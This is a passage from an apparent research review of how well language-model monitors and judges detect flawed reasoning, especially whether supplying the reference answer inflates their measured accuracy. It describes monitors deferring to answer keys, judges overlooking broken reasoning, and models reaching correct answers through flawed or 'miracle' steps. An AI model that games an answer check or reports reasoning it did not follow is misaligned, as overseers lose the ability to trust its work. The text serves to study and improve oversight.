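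A final answer is evidence about the argument that produced it, so a defender of reference answers can accept this arithmetic and still think that monitors should have them. Of the 237 traces in Yeadon and colleagues' set, 45% were flawed. The share was 16% (24 of 154) among traces with a correct answer and 100% among those with a wrong one. An auditor who knows whether a trace's answer is correct should therefore be more suspicious of traces with wrong answers. Yeadon and colleagues accept this, and call reliance on a trustworthy answer "not necessarily irrational".

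The answer can also help an auditor find an error. The 24 m excess in trace B is half of the 48 m in step 3, which suggests a missing factor of one half. If the monitor checks step 3 against the formula for distance under constant acceleration and finds the factor missing, it has found the error by checking. It used the answer only to decide where to look first, as a good physicist would.

People who investigate a known failure, such as an accident, always know the outcome, and nobody expects them to work as if it might not have happened. The experts who label benchmark traces usually know the answer too. Yeadon and colleagues knew the answers when they built the labels used to score their monitors, though they acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors in correct-answer traces easier to miss.

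These are good reasons to give a monitor the answer whenever one exists. If a monitor will always have a trusted answer key, testing it without the key would understate its performance. But these reasons concern how an auditor should use evidence, so they are consistent with the inflation argument, which is that a monitor's score with the key is weak evidence of how well it would perform without one.

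### Graders who defer to the reference, and graders who ignore it

The defender also argues that a grader without a reference accepts wrong work that looks plausible. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, using 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote the answers, and the majority verdict of three human markers served as the correct mark.

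Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then marked each answer under three conditions: with no solution, with the official solution, and with a false solution. The researchers made the false solutions by corrupting the official answer, for example by flipping its sign, doubling it or multiplying it by ten. The error in the table is the difference between the models' average mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. Individual human markers differed from their own majority by 0.051 on the same scale.

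| | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |
| Rank correlation with human marks | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

The official solution cut the error by about a third and was especially useful against plausible mistakes. It reduced the number of questions on which all five models gave full marks to an answer that the humans had marked zero from 13 to 2. One of the 13 asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 had left out atmospheric pressure and got 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million.

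The opposite mistake, in which all five models gave zero to an answer that the humans had accepted in full, rose from 9 cases to 12. On a question about how much longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one, the models rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook's answer was 9.4. The marking study suggests that models may match answers too strictly to an explicit reference and so reject valid ones in a different form, but a rise of three cases is too small to establish this.

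The false solutions hurt the models' marking much more than the official ones helped it. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that human markers had judged fully correct. The models still ranked answers in roughly the right order, but they had clearly compared many of them with the reference instead of checking the physics.

The models deferred to the solution partly because they were following the prompt. When given a solution, they were told to compare the answer with it and be strict, rather than to assess scientific correctness, although they could still credit a clearly correct alternative method. The models returned a mark with no written reasoning, and in a pilot with one of them, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the error both with and without the official solution. Most of the questions were worth only one or two marks, so marking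 them relies more on comparing answers than auditing a ten-step derivation does.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found models making the opposite mistake. They took short factual questions from four public datasets and replaced each reference answer with a false one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible alternative. Thirteen models then judged whether a candidate answer was correct according to the reference. Half of the candidates matched the reference. A judge that followed its instructions would score equally well with true and false references, since it only had to compare the candidate with the reference.

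Many judges did not grade by the reference when it was false. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random false ones, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Rejecting every candidate would have scored 50%, and the most common failure was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. The gap nearly disappeared when the false reference was one the judge itself accepted as correct. The judges could evidently compare two answers, but made errors when the reference contradicted their own knowledge.

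Both experiments used false references, but marking a correct answer wrong because it disagreed with the false key counted as an error in the marking study and as the right response in the study by Lee and colleagues. In the latter study, GPT-5 scored 95.3% on SciQ with random false references and 97.6% with the true ones, which means it followed the false key almost every time.

The results are consistent if a reference has the most influence where the model has no confident answer. A model may be able to recall a fact from school science, and a random replacement for that fact can be absurd. The model would have to calculate the numerical answer to a textbook problem, and an answer twice as large looks no less likely. Long derivations are more like the textbook problem, so the deference in the marking study is probably the better guide to audits of traces. The answer-swap experiment by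 Yeadon and colleagues, which gave monitors a false answer for an unchanged trace, also found strong deference.

### Hard cases for the definition

Telling a debugger that the conclusion is wrong is not leakage if the task being measured is to find the cause, because the person or model doing this work in practice will also know about the failure. The result then applies only to locating errors in traces already known to be wrong.

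Even an answer-blind test overstates how well a monitor can stop an agent before it acts, because the test shows the monitor where the reasoning ends up. Yeadon and colleagues also ran their monitors one step at a time with the later steps hidden. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.614, compared with 0.637 when the monitors saw the whole trace without the answer key, and exact localization was 0.196, compared with 0.261. Hiding the conclusion may not account for the whole difference, because a monitor that gives a verdict at every step also has more chances to raise a false alarm.

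Later steps can influence a judgement even when no answer key exists. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only whether the judge could see the steps after the one it was scoring. When those steps were visible, the judge's verdict moved to a later point in 59 of 70 episodes. An evaluation of live monitoring therefore has to withhold later steps as well as the answer key.

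#### A monitor that makes its own key

A monitor can also solve the problem itself and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judge models on 21 tasks, including school mathematics and multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Each judge first answered a question, then graded weaker models' answers to it. In the ordinary condition, the judge reasoned about the weaker model's answer. In the other condition, the prompt also included the judge's own earlier answer, labelled as the reference.

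Under ordinary judging, whether a judge could solve a question was only weakly related to whether it graded answers to that question correctly. The correlation, adjusted for whether the graded answer was right, was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. With the self-made reference, it rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33. Some of this rise is built into the method, because a judge that compares carefully against its own answer will grade correctly whenever that answer is right and will tend to reject correct work when it is wrong. On MMLU Pro, the multiple-choice set, the method beat ordinary judging only for judges that could answer more than half the questions, and Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ on other datasets.

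A monitor that works out the answer itself receives no outside information, so this is not outcome leakage. Error detection that relies on a self-made key can carry over to live use, unlike detection that relies on a supplied one, as long as the monitor can solve the problems it will face there. That condition is hardest to meet when a weaker model monitors a stronger one. A self-made key also has the same limitation as a supplied key. A monitor that correctly works out 84 m has no more reason to suspect trace C than one that reads 84 m in its prompt. So an answer-blind score can still partly measure problem solving rather than how well the monitor follows someone else's argument.

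*How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?* (Algaba, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well readers can predict whether a model's answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues report that the benefit of also seeing the model's reasoning, in full or in summary, varied substantially with the reader's strength and with whether the reader could see the original prompt. That is what one would expect if some readers judged correctness from the problem itself, by solving it or recognising that it was hard.

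#### A memorised answer

If a monitor's training data included a benchmark problem and its solution, the monitor may recall the answer even when the prompt omits it. The evaluator will still record the condition as answer-blind. Such recall is best counted as leakage, because it will not help the monitor on new problems. It is also hard to distinguish from solving the problem, since the monitor produces the answer itself in both cases.

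The questions in the marking study and their solutions are publicly available, so the "no solution" condition may not have been fully blind. If the models remembered some of the answers, the true benefit of supplying the official solution is larger than the measured fall from 0.127 to 0.083. The SciQ results show that remembered facts can override a reference printed in the prompt. Using problems written after the monitor's training data was collected would remove this doubt.

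#### A wrong key

Everything so far has assumed that the reference answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues took their problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. They reviewed 99 of its physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. The reviewed questions were text-only and needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ in the rest of the benchmark. They gave their monitors corrected answers for the 14 affected questions they kept.

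Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSICS*, found a similar problem while building a benchmark from doctoral qualifying exams. Trained annotators wrote the solutions, and a second annotator checked each one. Language-model agents then solved every problem without the reference and audited the key. The main audit corrected a reference answer in 245 (24%) of the 1,034 problems eventually released. Zhao and colleagues then reviewed the answers that all five leading models had missed and removed 75 problems with confirmed defects.

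When the answer key is wrong, a mismatched answer is no longer evidence of a flawed argument. A sound trace disagrees with the key, and a flawed trace that makes the same mistake as the key agrees with it. If the labels are accurate, this lowers the score of a checker that only compares answers. In the earlier invented set of 100 clean and 50 flawed traces, if the key is wrong for 10 of the clean ones, the checker flags those 10. Its specificity falls to 0.90, and its balanced accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

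But examiners who trust the same key may record those 10 sound traces as flawed. The set then appears to contain 90 clean traces and 60 flawed ones, and 50 of the flawed ones have answers that disagree with the key. The checker flags those 50 and passes all 90 clean traces, so its measured balanced accuracy rises to 0.92. A monitor that reads the 10 sound traces carefully and passes them is scored as missing 10 errors.

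## Error detection with and without the answer

Because Yeadon and colleagues corrected the faulty reference answers, their main experiment measures how a correct reference answer affects a monitor. The evidence comes from a single preprint about one subject, and its most important result is based on 24 traces.

### The traces and the monitors

Humanity's Last Exam contains 228 questions in physics and related fields such as biophysics. Yeadon and colleagues kept only questions that had no images, because some monitors cannot read images, and that had a single exact answer, because a model can guess on multiple-choice questions. They also dropped questions that only tested recall, which left 99. They used nine of these to pilot the labelling and removed 11 more during labelling because the questions were ill-posed or had several defensible answers, leaving 79.

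GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one numbered solution per question, which gave 237 traces. The researchers inserted no errors, because planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes that models make. Physicists labelled about three-quarters of the traces, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the final labels. Of the traces, 130 were clean, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had correct answers but flawed reasoning.

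The eight monitors ranged from fairly weak models, such as Qwen3-32B, to Fable 5, a frontier model. Each monitor read a whole trace and reported whether it contained an error, the number of the first false step, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Their results without the reference answer were as follows.

| Monitor | Share of traces flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
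| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.945 | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.646 | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.300 | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.544 | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.283 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.232 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.447 | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 0.350 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

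Three of the eight monitors were close to chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97% of the flawed traces, but only because it flagged almost everything. Any average over the panel therefore mixes two monitors that can do the task fairly well with several that can barely do it.

### Three versions of the prompt

All three prompts contained the problem, the trace and the same definition of an error. The answer-blind prompt told the monitor that it did not have the reference answer and should judge from the problem and the physics.

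The second prompt added the reference answer but described it as an unverified proposal that could be right or wrong. It also warned that agreement with the proposal was not evidence of sound reasoning. The third prompt presented the same answer as "known correct" and told the monitor to use it as an aid. This certified version also warned that a solution can reach the correct answer despite an earlier false step, and it told the monitor to do more than check whether the answers match.

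The unverified answer was always correct, so the second and third prompts gave monitors the same information about the physics. The prompts differed in how far monitors could trust the answer, and in whether the prompt invited or discouraged reliance on it. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

### The average gain

Mean balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. Between the no-answer and certified-answer prompts, mean sensitivity rose from 0.619 to 0.836 and mean specificity from 0.655 to 0.757, so the monitors caught more flawed traces and raised fewer false alarms. Almost half of the gain in balanced accuracy appeared with the unverified answer, which the prompt told monitors not to assume was correct.

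The program that only compares final answers scores 0.888 on the same traces, well above the average monitor with the certified answer. These averages alone therefore don't show that the answer makes monitors much better at checking physics. Monitors also improved less at naming the step containing the error, from 0.261 to 0.379 of the flawed traces, than at flagging that there was an error.

Monitors still differed in accuracy when given the certified answer. Under each prompt, the best monitor's balanced accuracy was at least 0.27 higher than the worst's, while the answer raised balanced accuracy by 0.16 on average. Several of the stronger monitors did better without the answer than weaker ones did with it.

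### Where the gain came from

Yeadon and colleagues then split the flawed traces by whether the final answer was right. The table shows the change from the answer-blind prompt to the certified one. The levels in its first two rows are approximate because they are calculated from other averages in the preprint.

| | Without the answer | With the certified answer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
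| Wrong-answer traces flagged | 0.65 | 0.95 | +0.299 |
| Correct-answer flawed traces flagged | 0.52 | 0.44 | −0.083 |
| Clean traces passed | 0.655 | 0.757 | +0.102 |

On average, a monitor shown the correct answer caught about 25 more of the 83 wrong-answer traces than one without it, but about two fewer of the 24 flawed traces whose answer was correct.

To see how much these figures depend on the particular questions, the researchers randomly drew 79 questions from the original 79, allowing repeats, and recalculated every result, 2,000 times over. They kept each question's traces together because three solutions to one problem are not independent. For the flawed traces with correct answers, the middle 95% of the recalculated changes ran from −0.196 to +0.030, or from almost five fewer catches to not quite one more among the 24 traces.

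The estimated effect is negative, but the range includes zero, so the experiment does not prove that the answer made monitors worse on these traces. There is also no evidence of an improvement, and the top of the range is a gain of only 3 percentage points. Six of the eight monitors did worse with the answer, one did the same and one did slightly better. This pattern is weaker evidence of a decline than it seems because all eight read the same 24 traces, and a few unusual traces could have shifted all their results in the same direction.

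The contrast between the two kinds of flawed trace is much better established. The gain on wrong-answer traces exceeded the change on correct-answer flawed traces by 0.382 (interval 0.256 to 0.506), and the difference was positive for all eight monitors. The interval accounts only for the choice of questions, so it can't be used to predict how another monitor would behave.

Another calculation uses only the 154 traces with a correct answer, of which 24 were flawed and 130 were clean. Monitors' mean balanced accuracy in telling them apart was 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it. Seeing the certified answer made monitors pass more clean traces but also more flawed ones, so balanced accuracy barely changed. Dube, Rotello and Heit's account of belief bias, in which belief changes only how readily people accept an argument, would predict this pattern.

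The same test is impossible for traces with wrong answers, because all of them are flawed. A monitor that read these traces more carefully and a monitor that flagged every answer that didn't match the correct one would both have scored close to 100%.

The results of individual monitors favour the second explanation. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, while Fable 5 was the best of the panel. With the certified answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the wrong-answer traces and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%, a difference of about two traces. Adding one line to the prompt is unlikely to have enabled a weak model to check frontier physics, but the model could easily compare the trace's answer with the certified one. Both scores are so close to the maximum that a stronger monitor could not score much higher, so the near-tie does not show that Fable 5 was also just comparing answers.

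Knowing the answer should help less on a test that gives no credit for flagging a whole trace, and it did in one such test. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, had four models mark the faulty steps in solutions from PRMBench, a benchmark with labels for each step. They scored the models on individual steps and on finding the first error, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The benchmark's three error categories (redundant steps, logically invalid steps, and a mixed group that includes missing conditions) gave 12 comparisons across the four models. Eleven showed no significant difference, and the difference in the twelfth was negligible. Overall accuracy at finding the first error changed by one percentage point for each model.

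Ling and colleagues conclude that flaws in reasoning do not come from uncertainty about the answer. A simpler reading is that the answer helped little with this task. For example, a redundant step does not change the final answer, so comparing answers cannot reveal it.

### Bias or sound inference?

A monitor should be less suspicious of a trace when told that its answer is right. In this set, knowing that the answer is right lowers the odds that the trace is flawed from 107:130 to 24:130, a factor of about 4.5. A monitor that took this into account would need evidence about 4.5 times as strong from its own reading to be equally confident of an error.

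Most of the monitors' flags on these traces were wrong. At the panel's average rates, an answer-blind monitor flags about 12 of the 24 flawed traces and about 45 of the 130 clean ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags are correct. Many overseers would accept the effect of giving it the certified answer, which is about 13 fewer false alarms and about two more missed errors.

Whether they should accept it depends on how much harm a missed error does. If the monitor is meant to find faulty reasoning behind acceptable answers, the two additional misses are the cases it should catch, and checking the answer would have caught most of the others.

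*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as biased if its verdict shifts with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of the work stays the same. If the judge misjudges the work because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability, that is an error rather than a bias. Under this definition, a reasoning monitor whose verdict shifts with the final answer is biased only if that answer is irrelevant to its task.

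The correct answer is relevant to whether a trace contains a false step somewhere, as the counts above show, but much less relevant to a step that the monitor can check for itself. In the tram problem, learning that 84 m is correct gives a monitor reason to withdraw its flag on step 3 of trace C if it has only a vague doubt about the step, but not if it has worked through the step and found the factor of one half missing.

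When a monitor that has seen the correct answer reports no error, the verdict doesn't show why. The monitor may have found a possible error and sensibly discounted it, or seen that the answers matched and stopped reading closely. It may also have found a definite error and dismissed it because the answers matched, which would be hard to defend. When monitors gave a verdict before seeing the answer, they later withdrew correct flags as well as incorrect ones, but it is still unknown how firmly they had established the errors.

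Comparing the two sets of traces is also difficult because mistakes that leave the final answer correct may be harder to see than mistakes that make it wrong. The monitors did catch fewer of the first kind even without the reference answer. This would explain why the reference answer helped so much more in one set than in the other only if it also helps less with harder errors. Yeadon and colleagues addressed this by changing the reference answer while keeping the trace fixed, and the verdicts changed sharply.

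In this experiment, averaged over these monitors, the large gain from seeing the true answer came from traces with wrong final answers, where the mismatch revealed an error. There was no comparable gain on traces with correct final answers. These results do not establish that the monitors were irrational, or that seeing the answer could never help a monitor find an error behind a correct result.

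### What was wrong with the 24 traces

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 correct-answer flawed traces by the part the error played in the solution.

| Role of the error | Traces | Share flagged without the answer | Share flagged with the certified answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired later, or made while exploring an approach | 8 | 0.453 | 0.359 |
| In a supplementary claim that the question did not ask for | 7 | 0.446 | 0.375 |
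| Numerical or algebraic, but harmless to the result | 7 | 0.571 | 0.554 |
| Load-bearing: the argument for the answer fails | 2 | 0.875 | 0.562 |

In one repaired trace, a model first gave a value of one for a quantity describing a quantum channel, then several steps later calculated the correct value and used that instead. In one supplementary case, a model gave the right amplitude for a wave passing through a slab of material but described the wave's phase incorrectly. The question required only the amplitude.

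In the two cases that matter most, a solver reached the correct answer by luck. In one, the solver had to identify which group of parameters in a model of a violin would change when a mute added mass to the bridge, and whether the last parameter in that group, a resonance frequency, would go up or down. The solver correctly answered "down", but justified this by arguing that an amplitude, which is a different parameter, would decrease. The answer was right only because adding mass also lowers the resonance frequency.

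In the other lucky trace, the task was to count how many values in a list were below 14. The trace contains a false argument that two of the values are equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

These cases weaken the comparison with reward hacking. The main worry for oversight is an acceptable result with no valid argument behind it, and the set contains two such examples out of 237. In the other 22, a monitor had to report a false statement that a reader might reasonably regard as a slip. Under the study's rule, a monitor fails if it passes a trace that corrects its own mistake, but someone deciding whether to trust the solution might not mind.

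Recall fell in all four groups, so the repaired traces alone do not explain the decline. It fell most in the load-bearing group, from 14 of 16 verdicts to 9 of 16. But those verdicts come from eight monitors reading the same two solutions, so Yeadon and colleagues are right not to interpret that figure separately.

### How often correct answers rest on flawed steps

In this set, 16% of the traces with a correct answer contained a false step, and 1.3% contained one that the answer depended on. Other researchers have reported shares from 3.5% to almost 70%. The figures vary so much because the studies used different problems, models and, above all, definitions.

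Zheng and colleagues provided the early evidence in 2024, using solutions from models that developers have since replaced. Among solutions with a correct final answer, their annotators found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% of those to harder problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to problems in two olympiad-level collections (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The share rose with difficulty for every model they used. They counted missing justifications as errors, which may account for part of the rise, since hard problems offer more opportunities to leave one out.

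*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports much higher figures. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning, defined as a score below 0.8 on a measure of reasoning quality. The average on GSM8K was 55%, compared with 3.5% from expert annotators on problems from the same collection. The solutions came from different models, but that probably doesn't explain a sixteenfold gap. The score threshold probably flags a good deal of reasoning that an expert would not call an error.

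Automatic checks can also miss errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, two such checks together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions that reached the correct answer.

Human annotators also need a rule for what counts as an error. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), annotators looked for conceptual errors and for jumps that skipped essential steps, and they could disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. The rule in the physics experiment is almost the reverse, since it counts a false remark with no consequences as an error but excuses a missing derivation. Many of the 22 harmless traces might have passed under the annotators' rule, and some of the 130 clean ones might have failed.

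*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Four annotators examined solutions from a small model trained with rewards only for correct final answers, and the researchers sorted the flaws into six types.

| Type of flaw | What happens | Count |
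| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected preconditions | The model divides by x, say, without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | It tests a few cases and declares a rule for all of them | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The correct result appears with no valid derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
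| Irrelevant errors | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Errors that had no effect on the answer were the least common type in the mathematics study, about one in nine, but they make up nearly all of the physics set. Part of the difference again comes from the definitions, because several of the error types in the mathematics study are gaps in justification, which would often not count as errors under the physics labels. The model in the mathematics study was also much weaker than the three that wrote the physics traces.

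To investigate the miracle steps, Mang and colleagues had the model answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with a miracle step and 63% of problems with other flaws. The model could evidently reach many answers without the reasoning it wrote down. Mang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised some of them during training, which they consider a likely contributor but not a proven cause.

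Stronger models also made such mistakes, at rates of 4 in 29 for GPT-5, 8 in 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 in 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These rates apply to problems that tend to produce this mistake, because the 32 questions were chosen as ones where the small model's correct answers had always come from flawed reasoning. All four models are also at least a generation old. The physics set provides more recent evidence about current models on hard problems, but it has only 154 correct answers.

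### Judges that overlook broken reasoning

Separate research tests whether language models notice bad reasoning when the final answer is correct. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) called the failure to notice it fallacy-oversight bias and included it in CALM, a benchmark of biases in models that judge other models' answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated the test with newer judge models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*.

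The test uses 500 questions from school mathematics, competition mathematics and science. Each question has two responses that reach the correct answer, one clear and one muddled. A judge first chooses the better response, which is normally the clear one. The judge then chooses between the muddled response and a version of the clear one that a language model has rewritten so that its reasoning is nonsense but its conclusion is the same. The judge should now prefer the muddled response, the only one with sound reasoning.

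Judges sometimes change their verdict when they receive the same prompt twice. To allow for this, Lukassen and colleagues take the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the reasoning was broken and subtract the share that changed when the prompt was simply repeated. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 38% of its verdicts after the reasoning was broken and changed 3% on repetition, so by this measure it overlooked 35 flaws in 100.

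| Judge | Flaws overlooked per 100 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 31 to 40 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 4 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 to 4 |

The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These models missed between 1% and 12% of the flaws.

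These results look far better than those of the physics monitors, which missed about half of the flawed traces with correct answers, but the broken reasoning in this test is absurd. In one example, the rewritten solution to a question about the price of a pen divides a book's price in a parallel universe by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. Noticing that this is nonsense requires no arithmetic. The judge also sees a sound solution beside the broken one and is asked which response is better overall, so it could reject the broken one for being unclear without finding any false step.

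The design has one advantage for studying outcome knowledge. Both responses reach the same correct answer, so a judge cannot choose between them by comparing answers. But no condition changes what the judge knows about the answer, so the 35 flaws that GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked do not show that the right answer distracted it. The model may have been unable to follow the reasoning at all, which is why Zhou and colleagues classify fallacy oversight as an error of judgment and leave it out of their benchmark of biases.

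Judges find subtler flaws harder to detect. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, compares language-model judges with a formal verifier, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from the premises cited. In one problem, a rule states that anything operational with dispensers is controlled. One model cited this rule to conclude that something was controlled, while another reached the same conclusion by citing only the facts that it was operational and had dispensers. The verifier rejected the second model's step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule.

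This is a single worked case, so it can't be used to estimate a rate. The conclusion was also true and the rule was available in the problem, so by the physics study's definition of an error, a monitor would have been right to pass the step.

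## Finding an error and reasoning backward to one

A monitor that reports an error in step 4 may have worked through the step and found it false. It may also have reasoned backward, judging the conclusion wrong and then picking a step that could plausibly be responsible, or it may have described a fault that step 4 does not contain. All three can produce the same step number, and a localization score depends only on that number.

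In the tram problem, trace B reaches 108 m instead of 84 m because step 3 omits a factor of one half. A monitor that checks the trace finds this omission, but one that reasons backward from the 24 m excess might blame either step 3 or step 5, which is sound. An invented error is easiest to see in trace A, which is correct throughout. If an experimenter falsely tells the monitor that the right answer is 108 m, the monitor might fit the trace to that answer by claiming that step 3 should not contain a factor of one half, even though the laws of physics require it.

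A single report can involve both backward reasoning, which is a way of choosing a step, and an invented fault, which is a false claim about a step. Monitors also object to sound steps when they have no reference answer. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, answer-blind monitors flagged about a third of the clean traces.

The three cases should produce different results when an experimenter changes what the monitor knows or asks it for more than a number. These tests are useful because the experimenter cannot watch the monitor choose a step.

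| | With a different supplied answer | With later steps hidden | When it must state and repair the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **It checked the step** | The flag stays where it was | The flag stays, because the fault is already visible | It names the real mistake, and the corrected line is true |
| **It reasoned backward** | The flag moves or disappears | The flag disappears, unless the monitor can work out the answer itself | The repair produces the supplied answer, whether or not the line was wrong |
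| **It invented a fault** | If the answer prompted the claim, a new answer brings a new claim or none | The flag may stay, because the false claim can concern that step alone | It names a mistake that isn't there, and the repair makes a true line false |

Two mistakes cancel in Trace C, so correcting step 3 alone changes the total from the correct 84 m to 60 m. A monitor that has checked the physics should make this correction anyway, but one that is trying to reach 84 m has no reason to. The repair can therefore reveal how the monitor found the error.

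These predictions are less reliable for weakly held flags, which a monitor may sensibly drop on learning that the answer is right.

### Where the flags fell

Yeadon and colleagues recorded which step each flag named. The table shows how their eight monitors' verdicts on the 107 flawed traces divided up. (The figures for exact hits are averages over monitors, and the others pool all verdicts, which makes almost no difference here.)

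| Position of the flag | Without the answer | With the certified answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first false step | 0.147 | 0.110 |
| On the first false step | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| After the first false step | 0.209 | 0.347 |
| No flag, or no step named | 0.383 | 0.165 |

With the answer, monitors missed far fewer flawed traces. Exact hits rose by 0.118, but flags that fell too late rose by 0.138. To see how accurate the flags were, divide the exact hits by all the flags that named a step:

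without the answer: 0.261 / (1 − 0.383) ≈ 0.42

with the certified answer: 0.379 / (1 − 0.165) ≈ 0.45

When monitors with the answer flagged a flawed trace, they were only slightly more likely than monitors without it to name the right step. Their mistakes changed more, with late flags rising from 34% to 42% of the total and early flags falling from 24% to 13%.

This comparison may understate how much the answer helped. The additional flags were on traces whose errors monitors tended to miss without the answer, and such errors may be harder to locate. If so, the 45% accuracy comes from a harder mix of traces, and the answer could have improved accuracy on traces of equal difficulty.

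The clearest cases give some support to this more favourable reading. The labels are uncertain, since the physicists and the language models that helped label the traces chose the same step only 51% of the time when both named one. But on the 19 traces where the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed, exact localization rose from 0.382 without the answer to 0.632 with it. Nineteen traces is a small sample, and labellers agree more often on obvious errors, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the view that the answer only makes monitors more likely to report an error.

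### Correcting for luck

A monitor can hit the right step by accident only if it raises a flag, so more flags bring more lucky hits. Yeadon and colleagues allowed for this by calculating what each monitor would score if it flagged the same traces but chose the step at random. They then computed a skill score:

skill = (L − L_chance) / (1 − L_chance)

L is exact localization and L_chance is the score from random placement. Skill is 0 for a monitor that does no better than random placement and 1 for a perfect one. Mean skill was 0.199 without the answer and 0.306 with it. These figures imply that random placement would score about 0.08 without the answer and 0.10 with it, so luck explains only about 0.03 of the 0.118 rise in exact hits.

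The correction removes luck but not the effect of raising more flags. If monitors with the answer had flagged as many traces as they did but kept the old accuracy of 0.42 per flag, their exact localization would have been 0.42 × 0.835, or about 0.35, and their skill about 0.28. More frequent flagging alone would therefore produce most of the rise in skill from 0.199 to 0.306.

A monitor can also beat random placement by reasoning backward from the correct answer. In trace B, for example, the size of the excess makes step 3 a better guess than most. A skill score above zero therefore shows that a monitor's choices carry information about where the error is, but not that the monitor found the error by checking.

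Neighbouring steps were often both defensible as the first error, so Yeadon and colleagues also tried counting any flag within one step of the label as correct. This raised localization by 0.111 without the answer and 0.139 with it. Random placement gained even more, 0.136 and 0.185, because a target three steps wide is much easier to hit. The skill scores hardly changed, at 0.201 and 0.321, so the wider target gave monitors higher marks without revealing any more skill. The random baseline also spreads its flags evenly, whereas the monitors favoured early steps, and a baseline with the same habit would be harder to beat. (Positional habits matter even more when a model has to blame one step of a long agent run.)

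One would expect backward reasoning to produce late flags. A monitor that starts from a wrong answer and works backward reaches an error's consequences before the error itself, and it may stop there. In trace B, it would reach the false total in step 6 before the missing factor in step 3. But a monitor that reads forward can also flag too late if it overlooks a subtle slip and notices a problem only when a later line gives an implausible value. Yeadon and colleagues say their design does not establish which happened.

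Another condition bears more directly on the question. Each monitor first gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the certified answer and could revise. Of the traces they had initially passed, monitors then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers, compared with 18.0% of the flawed ones with correct answers. They had already read every step of these traces and reported no error, so in most cases the answer must have prompted the objection. Yet exact localization was also highest in this condition, at 0.418. Learning that the conclusion was wrong evidently helped monitors find some real errors, though it also led them to report some that merely justified rejecting the trace.

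### Planted errors and early flags

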